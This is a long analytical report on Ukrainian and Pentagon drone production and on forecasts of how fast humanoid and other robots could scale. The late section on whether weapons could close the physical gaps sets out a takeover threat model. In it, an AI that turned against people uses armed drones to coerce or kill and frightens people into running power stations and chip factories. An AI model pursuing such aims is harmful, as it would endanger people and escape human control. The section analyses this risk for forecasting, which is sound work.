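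That leaves most of the price unexplained. Some of it may cover ground stations, testing and development, which American firms spread over a few thousand drones while the largest Ukrainian firms spread theirs over hundreds of thousands. If so, the price should fall as orders grow, and the $3,000 target is achievable.

The parts shortage also arose at a very small scale. The 22,320 drones on order in August needed about 89,000 motors, fewer than the Ukrainian start-up Motor-G makes in a month. But an American competitor would have to make its motors without the Chinese magnets that Motor-G uses.

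### Buying from a country at war

Some of the Pentagon's best suppliers gained their experience in Ukraine. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and the London firm Skycutter developed the fibre-optic drone that won the first Gauntlet with 99.3 points out of 100. Perennial designed an interceptor for Ukrainian forces. When the Pentagon tested bomber drones on 13 November 2026, six of the eight competing companies were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*.

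F-Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, shipped 2,000 of its F10 FPV drones to the Pentagon in July. The US military then ordered 1,320 more, due by the end of November. The company was still waiting for Ukrainian export approval when it announced the second order, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *F-Drones has received an additional order to supply the Pentagon*. F-Drones says the exports won't affect the front, which is easy to believe because the two orders together equal about ten hours of Ukraine's own FPV supply in 2025.

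F-Drones adapted the F10 from a model that Ukrainian soldiers have used since 2024, and it plans to license the design for assembly in the United States, according to RBC-Ukraine's *США дополнительно заказали 1320 украинских FPV-дронов F10 в пределах Drone Dominance*. A country at peace can therefore buy a design based on one used in combat, but it still has to find parts that its own rules allow.

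European governments have mostly paid for production in Ukraine, under the Danish model. This spending is evidence of how far Ukrainian factories can expand, but it is little evidence of how fast European ones could. Some production is moving west, and one of Ukraine's largest drone makers has opened a factory in Germany. The EU and Ukraine also reached a drone deal in July 2026, but a deal that recent is weak evidence of what Europe can build. Even with a firm order and a delivery schedule, the American companies took more than five months to deliver 60 per cent of their order.

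### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed soldiers, officials and company staff about why the American military adopts autonomous drones slowly. He sorts the causes into eight barriers and estimates how a total war against a country such as China would affect each one.

| Barrier | An example he gives | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the sensors and computers that full autonomy needs | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
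| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing an ageing drone with helicopters for a decade, although units left it at home | Slows the early stages, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Replicator drone | Mostly disappears |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American firms depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Capacity grows, but high wages and missing parts remain |
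| Testing | A Navy helicopter drone flew in 2013 but had no clearance for operations until 2019 | Speeds up, above a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Ukrainian pilots needed over a year to begin flying F-16s in combat | Remains difficult, because forces must retrain and reorganise |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Speeds up, but people still approve the use of force |

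His evidence on industry covers more than drones. Chinese models make up 90 per cent of the US commercial drone market, and China is on track to dominate the market for the simple chips that control flight and communications. A builder of unmanned ships told him that some electronic parts for motors have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American. Shipbuilders also compete for engines with AI data centres, which use them in generators.

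Drone Dominance supports Steckler's view that industry would be harder to fix than purchasing procedure. Without fighting a total war, the Pentagon replaced purchases that take years with six-month competitions. Companies won contracts quickly and then ran out of parts. Wartime powers could have done little about the shortage in a few months, because someone still has to build the factories that make the parts.

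Steckler's predictions about war rest on historical examples, which don't all support a fast build-up. The United States created its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it had already spent two years supporting its allies. It rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. Steckler also notes that American wars usually take place far from home. A distant war might not remove political and bureaucratic obstacles as thoroughly as the invasion did in Ukraine.

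The United States has had one recent success. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract to build LUCAS, a long-range drone copied from the Shahed. Less than a year later, LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran. The company started work before that war and used a design that others had already proven. Steckler says it is unclear how many drones the company could make.

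China is the main example of mass production without a war. Its companies make over 80 per cent of the drones sold worldwide, and they built that industry in peacetime by selling to hobbyists, photographers and farmers. Large, steady demand and a supply of cheap parts were enough, over many years.

The United States has not tested how much it could increase drone production just by spending more. Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, at the previous year's exchange rate. Drone Dominance's two-year budget is about a seventh of that, and roughly 0.1 per cent of one year's US defence spending. More money would not have produced compliant motors by August, but promising several years of orders might persuade more companies to make them.

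### Is it better to wait?

Peacetime governments have good reason not to stockpile drones, because new battlefield technology in Ukraine goes out of date within weeks. American Switchblades struggled against Russian jamming because the Pentagon's tests had not prepared them for it. If a country had stockpiled a million radio-controlled FPV drones in 2023, all of them would have been exposed to the same jamming, just before fibre-optic models spread. Batteries also lose capacity in storage.

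Officials running the Pentagon's Replicator initiative planned to replace each system with a newer design much sooner than they would replace a ship or an aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

A stockpile would also run out quickly. Steckler says Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, the 200,000 drones that the Pentagon wants by 2027 would last about three weeks. A year's supply, 3.3 million drones, would cost about $10 billion even at the target price of $3,000 each, and many would be out of date before they were used.

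But a country that waits to build factories would lose far more than a few weeks. Even in wartime, the largest Ukrainian drone makers took years to reach their current output. Steckler concludes that what the US military has built, tested and trained with before a war will matter much more than what it can improvise once one starts.

The two arguments apply to different parts of a drone, since radios and software go out of date quickly while frames and motors change more slowly. A government could therefore store parts, add the radios last, and place regular orders to keep factories working. Drone Dominance partly does this by buying in batches. If the Pentagon had bought all 200,000 drones after the first Gauntlet, it would have filled its stores with models that mostly couldn't fly 10 kilometres.

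Six months between batches is still slow by Ukrainian standards, and the drones also need pilots. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course for drone operators lasts three weeks and runs six times a year.

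## How fast could other robots scale up, judging by the drones?

If buyers suddenly wanted humanoid robots as badly as Ukraine wanted drones, then three years later factories could probably make between 1.5 million and 10 million a year, up from about 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière estimated this range for Epoch AI from past surges in production. Ukraine's drones support the range less than one might expect, because by the study's measure the war sped up drone production less than any other demand shock on its list. Humanoids also need precision gears, which the world makes in much smaller numbers than the motors and cameras in a drone.

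### What factories make today

Denain and Rivière estimate current output for five kinds of robot. The last column converts their doubling times into annual multipliers.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |
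| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds, including those that move goods around warehouses, were shipped in 2025. That is less than 1 per cent of 33 million.

Humanoids are growing fastest, but people mostly buy them for research or marketing. ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* notes that commercial customers of Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, seem mostly to use its robots for dancing. A separate Epoch AI report on robot manipulation explains why few buyers put them to work. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and skills learned in one setting often don't carry over to another. Humanoids haven't yet had the demand shock that would test how fast they can scale up.

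Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies buy them for inspection and security. Output rose from a few thousand to 81,000 while Chinese makers undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent. The cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

Robot arms have the longest record. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts installations in 2025 at more than 600,000, slightly above Epoch's estimate, and forecasts 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, installations would take more than nine years to double, so the industry isn't expecting a demand shock. Its fastest recent growth came when Chinese factories automated, and worldwide installations rose from about 213,000 in 2014 to 393,000 in 2017, according to regional figures in the federation's *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Even then, installations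 doubled only about every 41 months.

### How much did the war speed up drone production?

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a demand shock by comparing annual multipliers before and after six such shocks. The speed-up is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
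| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, since 2022 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| World FPV drones, since 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 30 months |

They conclude that shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". The planes, tanks and shells fall in that range, but the drones, the only recent example of a robot in the table, fall below it.

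The drone row is also hard to match with what happened in Ukraine. A multiplier of 1.32 would have turned a few thousand drones in 2022 into about 9,000 in 2025, but Denain and Rivière themselves put FPV output at more than 2 million a year. The row must therefore cover a much larger market than wartime FPV drones, though the table gives multipliers without starting numbers.

The market may be all the world's drones, whose 33-month doubling time equals an annual multiplier of 1.29. Production figures are consistent with this explanation. If world output doubled every 33 months to reach 16 million in 2025, it was about 7.5 million in 2022. At the pre-war multiplier of 1.11, it would have reached only 10.3 million by 2025, or 5.7 million fewer. Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025 and Russia probably made 2 to 4 million FPV drones, so the two countries could account for the entire difference.

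On that reading, 1.19 measures how much one war added to a world market that mostly carried on as before. Robots able to do most manual work would presumably be a shock that reached buyers everywhere, so 1.19 would understate their effect.

The drone row also looks weak because of the measure used. The war cut the doubling time in that row from about 80 months to 30, which made growth 2.7 times as fast. By the same measure, growth in American tank production became only 1.6 times as fast. The choice of measure matters a lot for four-legged robots, which now double every 10 months. Multiplying their annual growth factor by 1.19 would shorten that to about 8 months, while dividing their doubling time by 2.7 would shorten it to less than 4. Neither rule is obviously more likely to carry over to other products.

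Denain and Rivière apply their range of 1.4 to 2.2 to a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027, when they assume the world will be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. Three years later, output would be 10 to 30 million a year. It would be about 5 million using the drone row's 1.19, and about 3 million with no shock. So most of the difference between their estimate and the existing trend comes from the data on tanks, planes and shells.

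### Three growth rates for three questions

Drone production doubled every 30 months, every 10 months or every 4 months, depending on which drones one counts.

| What grew | Period | Doubling time | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World drone market, as Denain and Rivière appear to count it | Since 2022 | 30 months | How much does one war speed up an industry that already makes millions of machines? |
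| All Ukrainian drones | 2023–2025 | 10 months | How fast can one country expand assembly once it has suppliers and experienced firms? |
| Ukrainian FPV drones | 2022–2025 | 4 months | How fast can a new product go from workshops to millions when shops already sell the parts? |

Uncertainty about Ukraine's output hardly affects the four-month doubling time. The Australian Army Research Centre puts FPV production at 4.5 million in 2025, 50 per cent more than Hospodářské noviny and Just Security do. It starts from about 5,000 drones in 2022, which makes the rise 900-fold, not the 900 per cent it reports. The doubling time would still be just under four months, because the extra 50 per cent accounts for only about half a doubling out of nearly ten.

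The world rate suits robot arms and robot vacuum cleaners because they already have large markets and many kinds of buyer, so a surge in demand from one country would speed up their growth only a little.

Ukraine's 10-month doubling time is a reasonable guide to how fast a single government could scale up a type of robot that its firms already know how to make. The number of ground robots in Ukraine grew about that fast or faster, though from a much smaller base. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 40 forecasters give a 25 per cent chance that Russia or Ukraine will deploy a million ground robots in a single year before 2031. Ukraine received about 15,000 in 2025, so reaching a million in 2030 would require deliveries to double every 10 months for five years.

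Humanoids should be compared with FPV drones by value rather than by number, because a humanoid costs far more than a drone. The four-month rate is therefore a poor guide to humanoids, even though the world made only 16,000 of them in 2025 and Ukraine made a few thousand FPV drones in 2022. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 as about $13,500. If the average humanoid cost that much, the 2025 output was worth $216 million, the same as 540,000 FPV drones at $400 each. Ukraine's annual FPV output passed that number between 2023 and 2024, and it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2023. Measured in money, humanoid output is already growing about as fast as FPV output did at the same stage, without the urgent need that the war created for drones.

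### Why humanoids can't follow the same path

Humanoids lack the ready supply of parts that FPV drones had. Ukraine increased its FPV output about 75-fold between 2022 and 2023, using parts that Chinese factories were already making for hobbyists. The same growth from 16,000 humanoids would mean 1.2 million the following year, but the world doesn't make enough gears for that many.

These gears are precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers for its hips, knees, elbows and other joints. An FPV drone needs none because its motors drive the propellers directly.

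| Reducer | Typical use | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other loaded joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Denain and Rivière therefore put the ceiling at 500,000 humanoids a year. If production keeps doubling every six months, it would reach that ceiling in mid-2028. The practical limit is lower, because the 500,000 figure leaves no reducers for robot arms, which now use many of them. Dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (the units that move a joint) in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot could need three times as many reducers. But robots in warehouses and light factories may not need such hands, and better software has often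 made simple grippers good enough.

Reducer output can grow, since making reducers takes precise machining but no clean rooms. Existing plans would double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If demand surged, Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible. That would be faster than Ukraine scaled up production of motors, which are simpler. After almost a year of mass production, Motor-G made only about a tenth of the motors Ukraine needed. But Motor-G was one start-up in a country under attack, while reducer makers in China would have suppliers, customers and experienced engineers nearby.

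Experts disagree about which part would run out first. McKinsey, in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, expects force and touch sensors to be the more lasting problem, because electric cars don't use them and so no large industry already makes them. Denain and Rivière think the world's supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. McKinsey also says that suppliers won't build large production lines until demand for humanoids grows, but humanoids will stay expensive until those lines exist. The hobby market had already solved this problem for drone makers.

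China would probably make most of the gears. About a dozen forecasters on Metaculus expect Chinese firms to account for two thirds of precision-reducer shipments by the end of 2030. A Western government that wanted to build humanoids quickly could then depend on China as Ukrainian drone makers do.

### Factories and workers

Ukrainian workshops could start assembling drones within weeks, but humanoids need purpose-built plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that construction takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Their fastest example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

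The floor-space estimate is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the humanoid maker Agility. The plant now makes 150 to 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. The estimate assumes it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about one robot a year for every 12 square feet, close to what car factories achieve. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

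The staffing estimate looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing is above the range they took from car plants, and they expect economies of scale to bring it down, but the gap is at least about sevenfold. RoboFab's plan comes to roughly 165 hours of work per humanoid, while even 120,000 workers would provide only about 24. An FPV drone takes three to eight hours.

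Eight hundred thousand workers is still a small number for China or the United States. Recruiting and training them would slow the first year or two more than it would limit output in the long run. Young Ukrainians without engineering degrees quickly learned to assemble drones, which is somewhat reassuring, though drones are much simpler machines.

### How many robots could the world make in 2030?

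Denain and Rivière then combine these limits to forecast annual output by the end of 2030, again supposing that a massive demand shock hits at the end of 2027. The last column shows estimates based on past demand shocks alone.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or near the limit | From past shocks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million | 10–30 million |
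| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million | 15–60 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion | 150–600 million |

Limits on parts and factories cut the humanoid forecast by about half compared with past shocks. They lower the top of the range even more for four-legged robots, because those robots also need reducers. The drone forecast barely changes. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to eventually limit drone production, but only at very high volumes.

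Drone production provides less evidence about magnets, which Tollast's study for RUSI (2025) treats as a critical weakness because China limits or closely checks sales to Ukraine. With four motors per drone and 20 grams of magnet in each motor, 200 million drones a year would need 16,000 tonnes, about 5 per cent of what China made in 2024. A billion would need 80,000 tonnes, over a quarter. The world could therefore supply the magnets for the lower forecasts, but a country that China refused to supply could not build nearly that many.

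It is also unclear who would buy 100 million drones a year. Armies buy millions because the drones are destroyed in use, but delivery drones can be reused. Forecasters on Metaculus expect at most about 500 million drone deliveries in any single year before 2031. If each drone made 20 trips a day, fewer than 70,000 drones could make all of those deliveries.

The humanoid forecast depends even more on demand, since today's humanoids can't do most of the work that would create it. Some forecasters do expect governments or companies to act early, with about 20 on Metaculus giving a 60 per cent chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. That would be roughly 50 times the $10 billion that Ukraine's defence ministry and its partners could have spent on drones at the level of the ministry's 2025 budget, though a project could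 launch without spending the full amount.

### How many drones exist at once?

Ukraine makes about seven times as many drones a year as the world makes robot arms, yet the world has many more robot arms than Ukraine has drones. When output and lifetimes are steady, the number of machines in existence (the stock) equals the number made each year (the flow) multiplied by their average lifetime in years.

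RUSI once estimated that an average Ukrainian drone lasted about a week, according to the Associated Press article *In Ukraine war, a race to acquire smarter, deadlier drones*. DOT-Chain Defence takes about eight days to deliver a drone that is in stock, so delivery and use together take roughly two weeks.

Robot arms last far longer than drones. The International Federation of Robotics assumes a service life of 12 years (Müller 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). A study from 2000 suggested that 15 years might be closer, while low-cost robots probably last less than five.

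| Machine | Made a year | Lifetime | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones | 4 million | 1 week | 77,000 |
| Ukrainian drones | 4 million | 2 weeks | 150,000 |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 10 years | 5.7 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 12 years | 6.8 million |

The actual stock of robot arms is smaller, because factories installed fewer in earlier years. Installations from 2014 to 2025 add up to 5.05 million, which matches the 5 million that the International Federation of Robotics reports. That is still more than 30 times the estimated stock of Ukrainian drones.

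The drone figure is much less certain, because the week-long lifetime dates from early in the war and lifetimes differ greatly between types. In 2022 RUSI estimated that a quadcopter survived three flights and a fixed-wing drone six, and The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) repeats those figures. An FPV drone normally flies once. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s E-300 drone bombers come home full of bullet holes* (2026) describes how heavy bombers last longer. Some models can either return or crash into the target.

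The National (2025), citing a RUSI paper, reports that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones on an average day, or 3.3 million a year. If it made 4 million, up to 700,000 could have gone into storage, on top of those on their way to the front. That would make the stock several times larger than 150,000. This estimate is rough, since a 10 per cent error in either annual figure would change it by more than 300,000. Shortages at the front also suggest that few drones wait long. OSW (2025) estimated that a typical brigade needed 2,500 FPV drones a month but was using several hundred.

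Reports on the whole war give a similar rate of drone use. Small Wars Journal reports 16,000 to 17,000 small-drone launches a day, which seems to cover both armies, and says that 80 to 90 per cent of the drones fail to complete their missions. Subtracting Ukraine's 9,000 leaves 7,000 to 8,000 a day for Russia, or 2.6 to 2.9 million a year, within the 2 to 4 million that seemed most likely for its output. The newsletter Trench Art reports that one of Ukraine's best drone brigades needed about seven sorties to destroy a target in March 2025. Most of those sorties used up the drone.

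The difference in working time is larger still. A quadcopter that survives three flights of 30 to 50 minutes works for about two hours in total. A robot arm on a single shift of 2,000 hours a year works for 24,000 hours in 12 years, about as long as 12,000 quadcopters combined. So making millions of drones a year is evidence of how fast factories can turn out a product, but those drones don't provide as much labor as millions of long-lasting robots would.

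High losses also kept Ukraine's factories busy. Maintaining a fleet of 150,000 drones that last two weeks takes about 4 million replacements a year, while maintaining 150,000 robot arms that last 12 years takes only 12,500. Makers of durable robots would therefore have to worry that demand will drop once customers have enough of them, as demand for weapons did when the Second World War ended. That could make them slower to build factories than drone makers were, unless the eventual fleet is enormous.

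In their debate, Cotra and Lee considered fleets of 100 million or a billion humanoids. If factories made 7.5 million a year in 2030, in the middle of the plausible range, and output then stopped growing, building 100 million would take about 13 years, close to Lee's estimate of 10 to 20. If output doubled every year instead, the total would pass 100 million in the fourth year. The time to a large fleet depends mostly on how long rapid growth continues after 2030. Ukraine's drone production is little evidence of that, because its growth slowed in the third year.

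Denain and Rivière also project current trends to 2031 and get 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These look like totals of every machine ever made, since their trend implies only about 73 million drones a year by then. The drone total would include many that armies had already blown up.

### If robots built robots

Forethought estimates that once AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots in the world could at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. The estimate covers the total stock of robots and other machines, whereas the drone figures describe annual output. Forethought reaches it in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

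One way to estimate the doubling time is to divide the value of factories' physical capital by the value they add each year. American manufacturing in 2022 had $5.4 of capital for every $2.6 of value added, so a factory that made only factory equipment would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as its own. This calculation ignores wages, which are about half the cost, but running automated factories day and night would roughly make up for this. Forethought also assumes that AI management would make the equipment two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

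The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own price:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works around the clock does three times as much, and one that works as well as the best employees does twice as much again, so it earns $240,000.
3. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.
4. New factories raise the cost, because a robot's price today only includes a small share of a building that lasts for years. Building them in a hurry costs more still. Together these push the doubling time to between one and two years.
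5. AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up part of the robot's price, which brings it back to about a year.

Forethought puts more weight on the factory method. It says in its main text that the first doubling would take on the order of a year, but in an appendix it says "a few years", so the estimate is imprecise. Forethought also assumes that AI management would raise productivity, and without that gain the factory method gives two years.

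Binder gets a similar result from more detailed data. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest an economy without human workers could grow by reinvesting its output. The economy would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its factory method, and both rely on American industrial statistics.

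One commenter on the discussion site LessWrong called the estimates in Forethought's post "systematically too slow", arguing that they underrate what superintelligent AI could do.

Ukraine's drone production isn't evidence for or against a one-year doubling of machines that reproduce without people, because drones don't build drones. Suppose a Ukrainian factory makes 10,000 FPV drones a month. At $400 each, they are worth $48 million a year, which is a lot compared with the value of a building, some workbenches and soldering equipment. Forethought's factory method would make it look able to copy itself within months. But the drones are destroyed at the front, and to expand, the factory has to hire people and buy parts and tools from elsewhere. Its growth therefore depends on orders, recruitment and Chinese suppliers. These were plentiful when FPV output doubled in two months in 2023. Doubling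 slowed to 15 months in 2025, probably mainly because the state had limited money to spend.

The drone record is more direct evidence on another of Forethought's assumptions, that robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on cost records from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. The price of comparable FPV drones seems to have fallen about 8 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, so halving the price would take about eight doublings. The evidence for that rate is weak, but the rate is a reason to doubt the faster end of Forethought's range for machines that firms assemble from parts they buy.

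Ukraine is most useful as a guide to the early years, before robots do much of the building. Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years even with capable AI, because the world has few autonomous robots today and too few machine tools to make more. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and idle factories would start up again. He thinks more people might work in factories during this boom. Ukraine went through a small version of it, in which local production of parts lagged assembly by a year or more. Robot makers would probably see a similar lag, longer for reducers and touch sensors than it was for drone frames.

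## Could weapons close the physical gaps before civilian robots do?

Weapons could plausibly give AI systems the means to threaten and kill people before civilian robots can do most manual work, but they would do much less to help AI systems survive without people. Armies tolerate more failure than civilian companies can. They buy armed drones by the million even though most of them miss, while a robotaxi company may have to take its cars off the freeway after two bad incidents. But people still build, charge, load and launch the drones, and drones that explode on contact can't do maintenance work such as repairing power lines.

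### Two gaps

An AI system that turned against people would lack two kinds of physical power. One is the power to coerce or destroy, for example by killing guards, blocking roads or frightening a government into giving way. The other is the power to mine, build, repair and run an economy, which the AI would need to do without the people who now maintain its chips and power stations.

Armed drones greatly increase destructive power. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the guidance company The Fourth Law, says in Noahpinion's *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* that an FPV drone costs about $500 and a modern tank probably around $5 million. Even at 29 drones per target destroyed, the most pessimistic estimate for 2024, an army would spend $14,500.

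Military drones and robots add little to the capacity to run an economy. Ground robots carry supplies and clear mines, which is also useful in peacetime, but they do so on a small scale. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved 300 tons in January 2026, about a dozen loads for an ordinary articulated lorry. The war has also paid for new factories that make motors, cameras and flight controllers, and civilian robot makers could use some of those parts. But FPV drones don't need precision gears, so their makers have had no reason to expand the supply of those gears, which limits humanoid production.

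The two gaps also affect each other. A drone force uses up its weapons within weeks, so it needs an economy behind it. But anyone with enough weapons can make other people work. An AI that could frighten or persuade enough people into running power stations and chip factories might go a long time without needing robots for those jobs.

### Why armies might move first

Military buyers accept machines that usually fail, as Ukraine did when it bought 3 million FPV drones in 2025. A commenter on RussellThor's *Drone Wars Endgame* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that self-driving cars have to be almost perfect, while armies can live with high failure rates as long as the enemy can't exploit them. His example was cluster munitions, 2 to 30 per cent of whose bomblets may fail to explode, though these unexploded bomblets are also why many countries have banned the weapons.

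Armies also need less permission to deploy robots than civilian users do. Ark Robotics sent its first robots to the front without government approval, and although Ukraine later introduced certification rules, it still certified hundreds of new drone models in 2026. Military customers don't sue manufacturers when a drone misses. But armies do have to avoid killing their own soldiers and civilians, which is one reason people still choose the targets for Ukraine's long-range strikes.

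Small improvements are worth paying for in a war because even a modest rise in hits covers the cost of a guidance module. Few civilian buyers gain as much from a slightly better robot, because their existing workers or simpler machines do the job well enough.

Fighting also gives armies new training data every day, but the data go out of date quickly because the enemy adapts. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, trains its software on more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will work, according to Steckler. No comparable data exist for unfamiliar battlefields, where opponents also try to fool the software. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable decoys and fake bunkers, and US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

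All of this describes Ukraine, a country fighting for its survival. Even there, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler, senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones and later fibre-optic ones because they seemed low-tech, and gave way only when fighting at the front made them necessary. Armies at peace can be slower than companies to adopt new technology. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre argued against buying more unmanned aircraft because they would take resources away from crewed ones.

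### Starship and Waymo

Lee's doubts about robots come partly from his own reporting. About six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship Technologies ran delivery robots, boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Cotra and Lee agree that this hasn't happened. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering work needed to make the robots more reliable, maintenance costs and thin profit margins.

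Starship has grown slowly since then, from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 at the end of 2025 (Stenlund, 2026, *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, a Swedish article relaying The Economist). In January 2026 the company was aiming for 12,000 by 2027 (wallstreet-online, *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*). Five months later it announced that it was leaving American campuses. It had served more than 60 of them, starting with George Mason in 2019, and is moving 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*). So the service that impressed Lee is closing, although the company has found other customers.

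Delivery robots have only recently begun to make economic sense. Starship says that, after twelve years of development, its robots are broadly cheaper than human couriers and that a delivery will soon cost less than a pound. People now have to intervene about 87 per cent less often per kilometre than they used to. Starship Technologies (2026) also claims to have made 10 million deliveries with a fleet of more than 3,000, or roughly 3,000 per robot. The true average is lower because Starship must have retired some robots, but even if it had built three times as many, each would have made about 1,000 deliveries. The only published average for a Ukrainian ground robot is seven or eight missions. An army could buy six times as many robots as Starship's whole fleet in one year partly because it didn't need them to last.

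Waymo has grown faster. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By October 2026 it had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The report of that plan relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter (KSL, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*).

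Growth in California has been slower. Rides there rose 50 per cent in the year to September, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. One possible reason is that the fleet grew faster than demand. Remote staff still had to help a car about once every 200 miles.

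Waymo's trouble on freeways shows how little failure civilian regulators accept. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after three entered a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, mentions no injuries in either incident. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

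Driverless cars also need a lot of human labour. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars in Nashville, where it opened an 80,000-square-foot depot in October. Its finance chief says robotaxis will take "a long time" to scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). Lyft also sells rides with human drivers, so it may have less reason to want robotaxis to scale quickly.

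| What grew | Period | Multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship's robots | 2018–2025 | 19 | 20 months |
| Starship's robots, if it meets its target | January 2026 to end of 2027 | 4.4 | 11 months |
| Waymo's paid rides | 2024–2026 | 10 | About 7 months |
| Waymo's rides in California | September 2025 to September 2026 | 1.5 | 21 months |
| Waymo's cars, if it carries out its plan | October 2026 to end of 2027 | 5 | 6 months |
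| Ground robots delivered to Ukraine | 2024–2025 | 3–7.5 | 4–8 months |

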